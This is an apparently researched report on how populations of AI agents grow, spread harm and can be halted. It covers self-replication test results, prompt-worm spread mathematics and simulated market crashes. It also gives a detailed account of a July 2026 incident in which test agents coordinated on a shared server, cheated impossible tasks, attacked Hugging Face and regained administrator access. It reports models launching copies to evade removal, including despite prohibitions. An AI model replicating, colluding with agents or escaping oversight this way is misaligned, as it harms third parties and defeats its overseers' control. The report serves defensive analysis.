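Suppose for simplicity that p stays at 0.5, with κ at 1 and μ at 0.2. Growth stops when 0.5·(1 − N/K) equals 0.2, at N = 0.6K. If the resources could support 10,000 agents, the population would settle at 6,000, with about 1,200 dropping out and being replaced in each interval. In general, the population settles at K·(1 − μ/(κ·p)). The formula has the same form for a worm when owners clean their machines without fixing the flaw that let the worm in.

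So finite resources cap this population without ending it. The shortage brings R down to 1, where additions balance losses, and the population levels off. If a purge removed nine-tenths of the agents, the survivors would again have plenty of resources and would bring the population back to 90% of its old level in about 15 intervals. Ending the population would require a loss rate that stayed above 0.5 until no agents remained.

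Adding cooperation changes this. The next table combines scarcity with the success rates from Crawley and Tanaka's example, again with κ at 1 and μ at 0.2.

| Agents that the resources could support (K) | Population threshold | Where the population settles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None, since it shrinks at every size | It dies out |
| 20,000 | About 570 | About 4,800 |
| 100,000 | About 480 | About 36,000 |

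With K at 10,000, the population never takes off, because scarcity cuts the gains from each success before cooperation has raised the success rate enough. R peaks at just under 1. With K at 20,000, the population takes off once it passes 570 agents, but a single purge could end it. Removing about 90% of the 4,800 agents would push the rest below that threshold, and their expected number would then fall without further action. A population that depends on cooperation is therefore easier to destroy than one whose members can each spread alone.

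Crawley and Tanaka work out a different cap, in which agents get in one another's way and their combined useful work peaks at 1,500 agents. Populations between about 760 and 2,610 then grow and larger ones shrink, so a growing population would settle near 2,610. They point out that this cap holds only if the congestion is unavoidable. A population that could idle its surplus agents or split into independent groups would escape it, much as a corrected version of Code Red escaped the limit that faulty random numbers had put on the original's spread. A shortage of chips is harder to escape, because agents can't fix it by organising themselves better.

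But K can also rise. It depends on how many computers agents can afford or break into and how much computing power each agent needs. If a new model does the same work on half as many chips, K doubles even with no new chips. The world's total computing power limits K, but a population could do a great deal of harm long before reaching that limit.

### What replication tests have found

RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks replication into tasks such as buying computing power or getting a copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives the latest figures for 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

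The tasks are simplified, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it. This weakens the case for relying on payment and identity checks to limit agents, since the models handled those obstacles best, at least in simplified form.

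Air and colleagues then tested the whole sequence in one run. They instructed models to copy an AI system onto deliberately vulnerable computers with no other defences.

| Model | Released | Success rate, leaving out runs where the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
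| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The success rate for Anthropic's Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. By comparison, increasing the number of agents from 16 to 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example raises success by ten percentage points. Some models often refused, and GPT-5.4 did so in more than half of its runs.

The models in the table installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of copying themselves, because their developers keep their parameters private. Further population growth depends on the installed model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. Its copies succeeded 9% and 6% of the time at the second and third machines in a chain, but each machine had a different weakness, so the later targets may have been harder. The best of the smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs.

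These results come from easy conditions, because the researchers gave the agents the address of a vulnerable machine with enough computing power. Such machines are a small fraction of those on the internet. Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main obstacle in practice, but expect it to get easier as models get smaller and suitable chips become more common. In the extended population model, this means K is small for now but growing.

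AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a reason to replicate without mentioning replication. The models were told to keep a service running while an automated process kept removing copies of it. In 14 of the 21 model configurations, they launched extra copies in at least half the runs. Most kept adding copies where the process was removing them, and only seven configurations ever set up a separate service that escaped it.

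The agents in these tests copied themselves to do a job that people had assigned, so the copying is poor evidence of a drive to survive. It does suggest that an ordinary instruction can lead to replication if copying helps. Liu and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which resource limits suppressed copying in some models, and a threat of shutdown could bring it back even when the instructions prohibited it.

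A population can also grow without copying. By Crawley and Tanaka's definition, a population of OpenAI's agents grew during the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, when they drew in other agents that were already running. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes another case from the same month, in which an agent shared its account with other agents in the same test and left them written instructions for working together. Agents recruited this way run on computing power that someone else is already paying for, so a chip shortage doesn't limit recruitment.

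Before these results, in November 2024, METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, reported that it had found no decisive barrier to rogue agents replicating on a large scale. This was an argument about future systems, since the models of 2024 could not complete all the steps. Air and colleagues describe how companies' rules on replication have changed. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a capability that would trigger stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that did not require them, and in 2026 it dropped replication from those triggers entirely. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Both companies gave replication less formal weight while success rates in tests were rising.

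### What removes agents

The loss rate, μ, includes everything that removes an agent from the population. Some losses come from built-in stops that work automatically, such as a spending limit or a password that expires. Others happen when people detect an agent and revoke its access. The equation adds the two together, but the built-in stops weaken if agents learn to get more money and renew their accounts.

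The split matters a great deal in Crawley and Tanaka's example. Suppose that κ is 1, and that half of the 0.2 loss rate comes from expiry and half from people. If people did nothing, μ would fall to 0.1 and the 16 agents, who succeed 10% of the time, would already be at the threshold. If people removed agents twice as fast, μ would rise to 0.3 and the threshold would climb from 463 to about 21,000. Because β is small, it takes a very large number of extra agents to make up for a modest rise in losses, and a small error in estimating μ leads to a large error in the threshold.

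In the model, an agent's risk of removal does not depend on how many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that a larger population may be easier to detect, which would add another cap on its size. But if defenders are short of staff, a larger population could instead lower each agent's risk. Suppose that a population adds 30% per interval and loses 10% to expiry, and that a security team can remove at most 100 agents per interval. The team will keep up while there are fewer than 500 agents and fall behind once there are more. This creates a threshold even for agents that do not cooperate, and it means that acting early takes much less effort than acting late, as Bagehot found with panics.

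How quickly people act depends on whose computers the agents are using. During the British tests in July 2026, agents acted against real people outside the exercise. According to iTnews, AISI ended the runs and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of a security alert, though the agents had been acting before the alert. AISI could stop them all because it controlled the machines. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing around 1 October, including real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

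Agents on stolen machines would probably last much longer. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion by people. Each copy in their own tests took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. If an attempt takes an hour and half of all agents survive for ten days, μ is about 0.3% per attempt. With κ at 1, even the 6% success rate at the third machine in the chain would give an R of about 20, provided every agent always had a suitable target to attack. The population would then settle at about 95% of the number the reachable machines could support. Companies might notice an agent occupying an expensive chip sooner than an ordinary intruder, but even if they detected agents ten times as fast, R would be about 2. Detection at these speeds would not stop a population from growing, so the main limit for now is the shortage of suitable machines that agents can find and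 break into.

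## Would separation and pauses stop a cascade among connected AI agents?

A cascade among AI agents that are already running needs only a link between them, such as a message channel or a share price they all watch, so a shortage of chips would not stop it. The most promising ways to stop it are therefore to cut the links or pause activity on them, measures that have worked in power grids and markets.

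### Infected agents and agents that work correctly

An AI agent receives instructions and information in the same form, as text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an order from its owner. A prompt worm exploits this weakness with text that tells the agent reading it to do something harmful and to pass the text on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews several that researchers built as demonstrations. Morris II travels by email, and each assistant that retrieves the email leaks data and forwards the worm. Another team planted a doctored image in one agent's memory, and it spread exponentially through a simulated population of up to a million agents as they chatted in pairs.

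Owners could repair the flaw that Code Red used, but a prompt worm relies on the agent's ability to follow instructions, which the agent needs to be useful. Defences can therefore make infection rarer but cannot rule it out. Attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Isolation still works because the worm spreads only through agents that have taken it in.

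Harm can also spread while every agent does its job properly. If one agent sells, the price falls, and other agents that watch the price may sensibly sell too. If a chatbot invents a court case, lawyers can spread it by citing it in good faith. No agent in such a chain is infected, so there is none to isolate. A brake has to act on the price or the record, for example by halting trade or checking the citation.

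Shared sources and shared models are links of this second kind. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents. All 15 read past prices, 14 read news, and 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. A false report can therefore reach nearly all of them at once. In April 2013, a false tweet from a hijacked news account wiped out $136 billion of market value in minutes, because automated systems traded on it before anyone checked it.

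Using models from different companies only partly prevents AI agents from failing together. A comparison of more than 350 models found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Haldane and May wanted banks to differ so that they would not all fail together, but AI models seem to be becoming more alike.

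### A fake headline in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena asked three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to manage 300 shares in a company. Some scenarios included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all the shares.

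Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but it also bought after falls when its holding was new.

The models did little better with real hoaxes. All three always sold on the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases on the 2013 tweet that named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had probably remembered the event instead of judging the claim, which would not help it with a new hoax.

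The researchers then let up to 800 agents with these habits trade a single stock worth $100 a share for a simulated hour. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, roughly as long as TradingAgents, a popular design, takes. Other simulated traders knew what the stock was worth and bought whenever the price fell below that. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 agents.

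| | Fake headline | Ordinary sale of 120,000 shares | Crash the size of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Luna agents | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek agents | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini agents | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| Any of the three, with automatic limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

After the fake headline, the share of runs in which the price fell at least 5% rose sharply with the number of DeepSeek agents, from 2% with 100 agents to 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. This population threshold differs from Crawley and Tanaka's because in these runs nobody recruits new agents and the existing ones do not cooperate.

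The 400 agents own 120,000 shares between them, exactly as many as the ordinary seller in the middle column. The agents do more damage because they sell faster. In the simulation, informed traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The price therefore settles roughly where they buy as fast as others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

The ordinary seller sells 200 shares a second for ten minutes, which gives a fall of $2.50. The agents that see the headline sell about 470 shares a second and finish within four minutes, which gives a fall of about $5.80. The simulated fall is larger because the orders arrive in lumps of 300 and each sale moves the price more once the market becomes volatile.

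In the last column, a simulated seller outside the agent population started the crash by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, and nobody deceived the agents. The fall put the holdings of DeepSeek's agents at a loss, so they sold too, much like the portfolio insurers of 1987, and nearly doubled the drop. Luna's agents ignored prices and did not add to the fall.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

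Wang and Saxena added the trading pause that American exchanges apply to single shares to the simulation. For shares in large companies, the rule allows the price to move up to 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. The pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents.

The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, and the average falls along with the price. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average at the end is $96.80. The lower edge of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price never reaches it. The same fall would have triggered the pause if it had happened within a few seconds.

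In the crash that began outside the agents, the exchange's rule paused trading about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the rule reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, removing a little over half of what the agents had added to it.

### Limits that do not ask the model

The two automatic limits in the table work without input from the model. One freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price drops sharply within a minute. It compares each drop with normal movement in a calm market, so it reacts to drops much smaller than 5%. The other caps each agent's holding and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Together they removed everything the agents had added to the two price shocks and reduced the crash after the fake headline to a dip of about 1%.

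The loss limit worked only because it stopped agents from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss order, which sells the holding after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs.

Checking the news helps against false news but not against falling prices. When agents acted on a headline only after a second source confirmed it, a fake headline had no effect. The check is weak when sources copy each other. When a copied report fooled a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in at least 80% of runs.

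Automatic limits can also halt trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the price freeze halted trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive setting reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5. But the freeze did not trap investors in a share whose true value had fallen. When the true value dropped by 8%, agents without limits pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and investors who sold near the bottom lost more than those who held.

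### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated share trades thinly, and it takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, a fake headline caused a crash in every run with 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those agents would all have to hold the same share and react the same way.

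The simulated agents may also be more synchronized than real ones. When agents' decision cycles varied from one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Both changes raised the number of agents needed for a crash, but neither eliminated the risk.

Other simplifications could bias the result in either direction. The simulated informed traders never doubt the share's value and never withdraw, whereas many buyers withdrew in 2010. Human investors might also step in sooner than the simulated ones. The agents' habits come from nine answers per situation, and this small sample matters most for Gemini, which rarely sold on price alone. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned an ordinary sale into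 a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

The automatic limits were tested under easier conditions than they would face in real life. Wang and Saxena applied the limits to every agent, so their results do not show how many owners could leave them out before crashes returned. The agents also did not know about the limits. Agents that could read the rules might rush to sell before a halt, as China's regulator thought traders had done in 2016.

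### How many readers a prompt worm needs

For infection, Wang and Saxena use the reproduction number in its simplest form:

R = k·p

Here k is the number of agents that read each infected agent's message, and p is the probability that a reader follows the instructions and passes them on. The values of p come from tests of how often models obey instructions planted in what they read. In one such test, the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed in 10.7% of cases. At that rate, R is 0.96 with nine readers and 1.07 with ten, so ten readers are enough for a worm to grow.

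Most worms would still die out at ten readers. Let q be the probability that a worm starting from one agent dies out. Each reader must either resist, with probability 1 − p, or catch the worm and start a chain that dies out too, with probability p·q. All k readers have to meet this condition, so

q = (1 − p + p·q)^k

With p at 10.7%, the chance of an outbreak, 1 − q, is 14% with ten readers and 85% with twenty. At twenty readers R is 2.14, and the final-size equation for epidemics implies that the worm would infect about 83% of a large, well-mixed population before too few uninfected readers remained to keep it spreading.

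The formula assumes that readers respond independently and that chains do not overlap, so it describes only the early phase of spread. Tests that measure obedience also overstate p, because an agent may follow an instruction without passing it on. But other models are easier to fool. Four readers are enough to sustain the spread for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which obeyed in 29.6% of cases, and two are enough for GPT-5.4 under attacks designed to get past its defences.

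When all the readers run the same model, a worm's success on one is probably not independent of its success on another. Suppose that 10.7% of worms work on every agent running a certain model and the rest never work. With twenty readers, R still averages 2.14, but the chance that a randomly chosen worm takes off falls from 85% to about 11%. Those that take off reach every agent they can contact. An attacker who can test worms on the same model beforehand will release only those, so the lower chance offers little protection against such an attacker.

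### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, connected agents in a real system spread a project among themselves. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks in ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, but they all installed software from one shared server, which did not keep its users apart. Agents discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

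The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

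Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted, and three hours later 76 had. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. On a board with 1,200 readers, R is above 1 if each post leads, on average, more than one of them to act on it and post in turn.

Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they expected it to help the group. The agents passed requests on much as a prompt worm does, though no attacker had planted one and no trick was needed to persuade them.

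Much of the cascade came from what the agents had in common. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same unreleased research model, which OpenAI says it had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the presence of a second model did not stop the spread. The agents also shared a server, a test and a belief about how the test would be marked.

Together, the agents reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. This is the kind of gain behind Crawley and Tanaka's population threshold. The evidence on the agents' motives is weaker than the counts of agents and messages, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of the material, and they warn that it made errors and tended to take the agents' side.

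### What interrupted the agents

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to an earlier message board, but they let the test continue | None |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic overloads the server, and OpenAI replaces it with a clean one | The board and its messages disappear |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests | Agents are exchanging messages again within about 20 hours |
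| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment | The attack shrinks sharply |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 19–20 July | After another alarm, OpenAI stops the test and disables 311 stores on the server that agents used for messages | The message boards close |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all use of the research model | No more agents run on it |

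In early July the agents hit a physical limit, as Slammer did when it filled network links. The overload stopped them from communicating and led to an investigation. OpenAI removed the login that all the agents shared and blocked the weaknesses they had used to take control of the server. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The pause gave staff enough time to fix the break-in, but they left the most important link in place, because the agents could still communicate by another route.

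On 12 July, two batches of agents with different starting times stopped together, including the attack's main organisers. Wijk and colleagues say they don't know why, but they think an external process killed the agents, because the agents had not been discussing a moment when many of them would run out of budget.

The attack may also have been losing its purpose. An important coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. So the decline on 12 July may have been partly natural, but the sudden stop makes it impossible to know how far the decline would have continued. The remaining agents were still active inside Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, when the company locked them out.

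Run budgets limited how long each agent lasted but did not limit the population in the same way. Some agents had enough budget to run for days. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger remaining budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others. When others were nearly out of budget, some agents recruited them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which replenished the population much as births replenish the hosts of an animal disease.

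Material the agents stored also outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found what earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every agent from the first wave would not have prevented this unless someone had also cleaned the storage.

OpenAI eventually stopped the spread by deliberately intervening on its own machines, but it was slow to recognize what it had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

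The attack stopped early, in the sense that it had clearly not run out of agents. The 1,200 agents on the board were probably no more than about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, though we do not know how many of the others could have found the board or would have joined it.

### A loop that did not run down

Connected agents can also keep each other busy without spreading anything to a third agent. The 2026 study *Agents of Chaos* reports a loop between two agents that lasted nine days. If each message draws exactly one reply, the reproduction number of messages is 1, so the exchange neither grows nor dies out, which is the simplest form of plateau. The agents will not run out of resources as long as their owners keep paying for computing power.

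Such a loop does little harm if the messages are short and nothing else depends on them, but an alarm that looks for rapid growth would miss it. A limit on the number of replies or on total spending would end the loop, because either would eventually force R to 0. A pause would not end it if the agents resumed the conversation afterwards.

### Seconds, minutes and days

How long a pause needs to be depends on what has to happen during it. Inertia gives a power grid's relays a second or two, which is enough because they act in a fraction of a second. The five-second trading pause of 2010 was long compared with the reaction time of automated traders. A pause that short would have little effect on agents that take four minutes to decide. Of 400 such agents on staggered cycles, only about eight would make a decision in any five seconds.

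A five-minute pause gives every such agent time to decide once, but its decision may not help. A model that sells after price falls may still sell after the pause, because the price will still be low. In the simulation, agents' orders queued during the exchange's pause, so the pause only postponed much of the selling. A pause helps if informed buyers use the time to return.

Slow decisions do act as a kind of inertia, because they spread the selling out. When DeepSeek's agents decided every 60 seconds, the outside crash reached 35.9%, compared with 17.3% when they decided every 240 seconds. Faster models would therefore remove this unplanned protection. But slowness is also dangerous, because an agent that has to consult its model before stopping may take four minutes to stop. A safer design would keep trading decisions slow but make the halt fast.

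In July 2026, agents organised within hours, while the people in charge needed days or weeks to respond. The shutdown came on 20 July, 23 days after the alarm of 27 June. OpenAI disabled the message stores within hours of the decisive investigation, so most of that time was spent recognising the problem. Slowing the agents would have helped only if someone had been looking for communication between them.

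### Limits on readers, mixed models and automatic halts

Wang and Saxena's k·p rule suggests limiting how many agents can read a message. With p at 10.7%, a limit of nine readers keeps R just below 1, at 0.96. This is a poor limit because a worm still infects about 27 agents on average, counting the first, before it dies out. With five readers, the average is about two.

The limit also has to apply to all of an agent's messages combined, because an infected agent that sends ten messages, each to nine different readers, reaches ninety. A better attack raises p, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high next year. A limit on the official channel would not have applied to the July agents, because they communicated through a server that nobody had intended for messages.

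Mixing models reduces some risks more than others. In the simulated market, the outside crash deepened to only 12.8% with a mix of the three models, against 17.3% with DeepSeek alone, because Luna does not sell when prices fall. But the fake headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 mixed agents, because all three models sell in response to it.

Mixing models helps more against a prompt worm that works on only one model. If the worm succeeds on 60% of agents running that model, two readers are enough for it to spread in a uniform population. If half the agents run a different model, its average success rate falls to 30% and it needs four readers. A message board with hundreds of readers would cancel that gain.

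The case is strongest for halts that do not wait for a model, at least in markets. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, such halts worked against both false news and falling prices, even when the agents were identical. Regulators already require something similar of conventional trading programs. American rules require brokers to block orders beyond preset limits, and European rules require a function that can cancel all unexecuted orders.

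The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when such controls failed. Old code became active on one of its servers by mistake, and within 45 minutes the firm's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million orders to the market. Yet none of the 15 designs for trading agents describes a halt that bypasses the model, and none of the seven with published code enforces a loss limit outside the model.

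Halting agents in other settings is harder because there may be no single number to watch, whereas every exchange and broker can see a price. In July 2026, the nearest equivalents were traffic on the shared server and alarms about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Either could have triggered a halt, but the 27 June alarm went to staff, who decided that the test could continue. An automatic halt then would have stopped the test 11 days before agents began the message board behind the attack. However, automatic halts would also have interrupted legitimate tests whenever the alarm was wrong, and staff would still have had to find and close the link before restarting.
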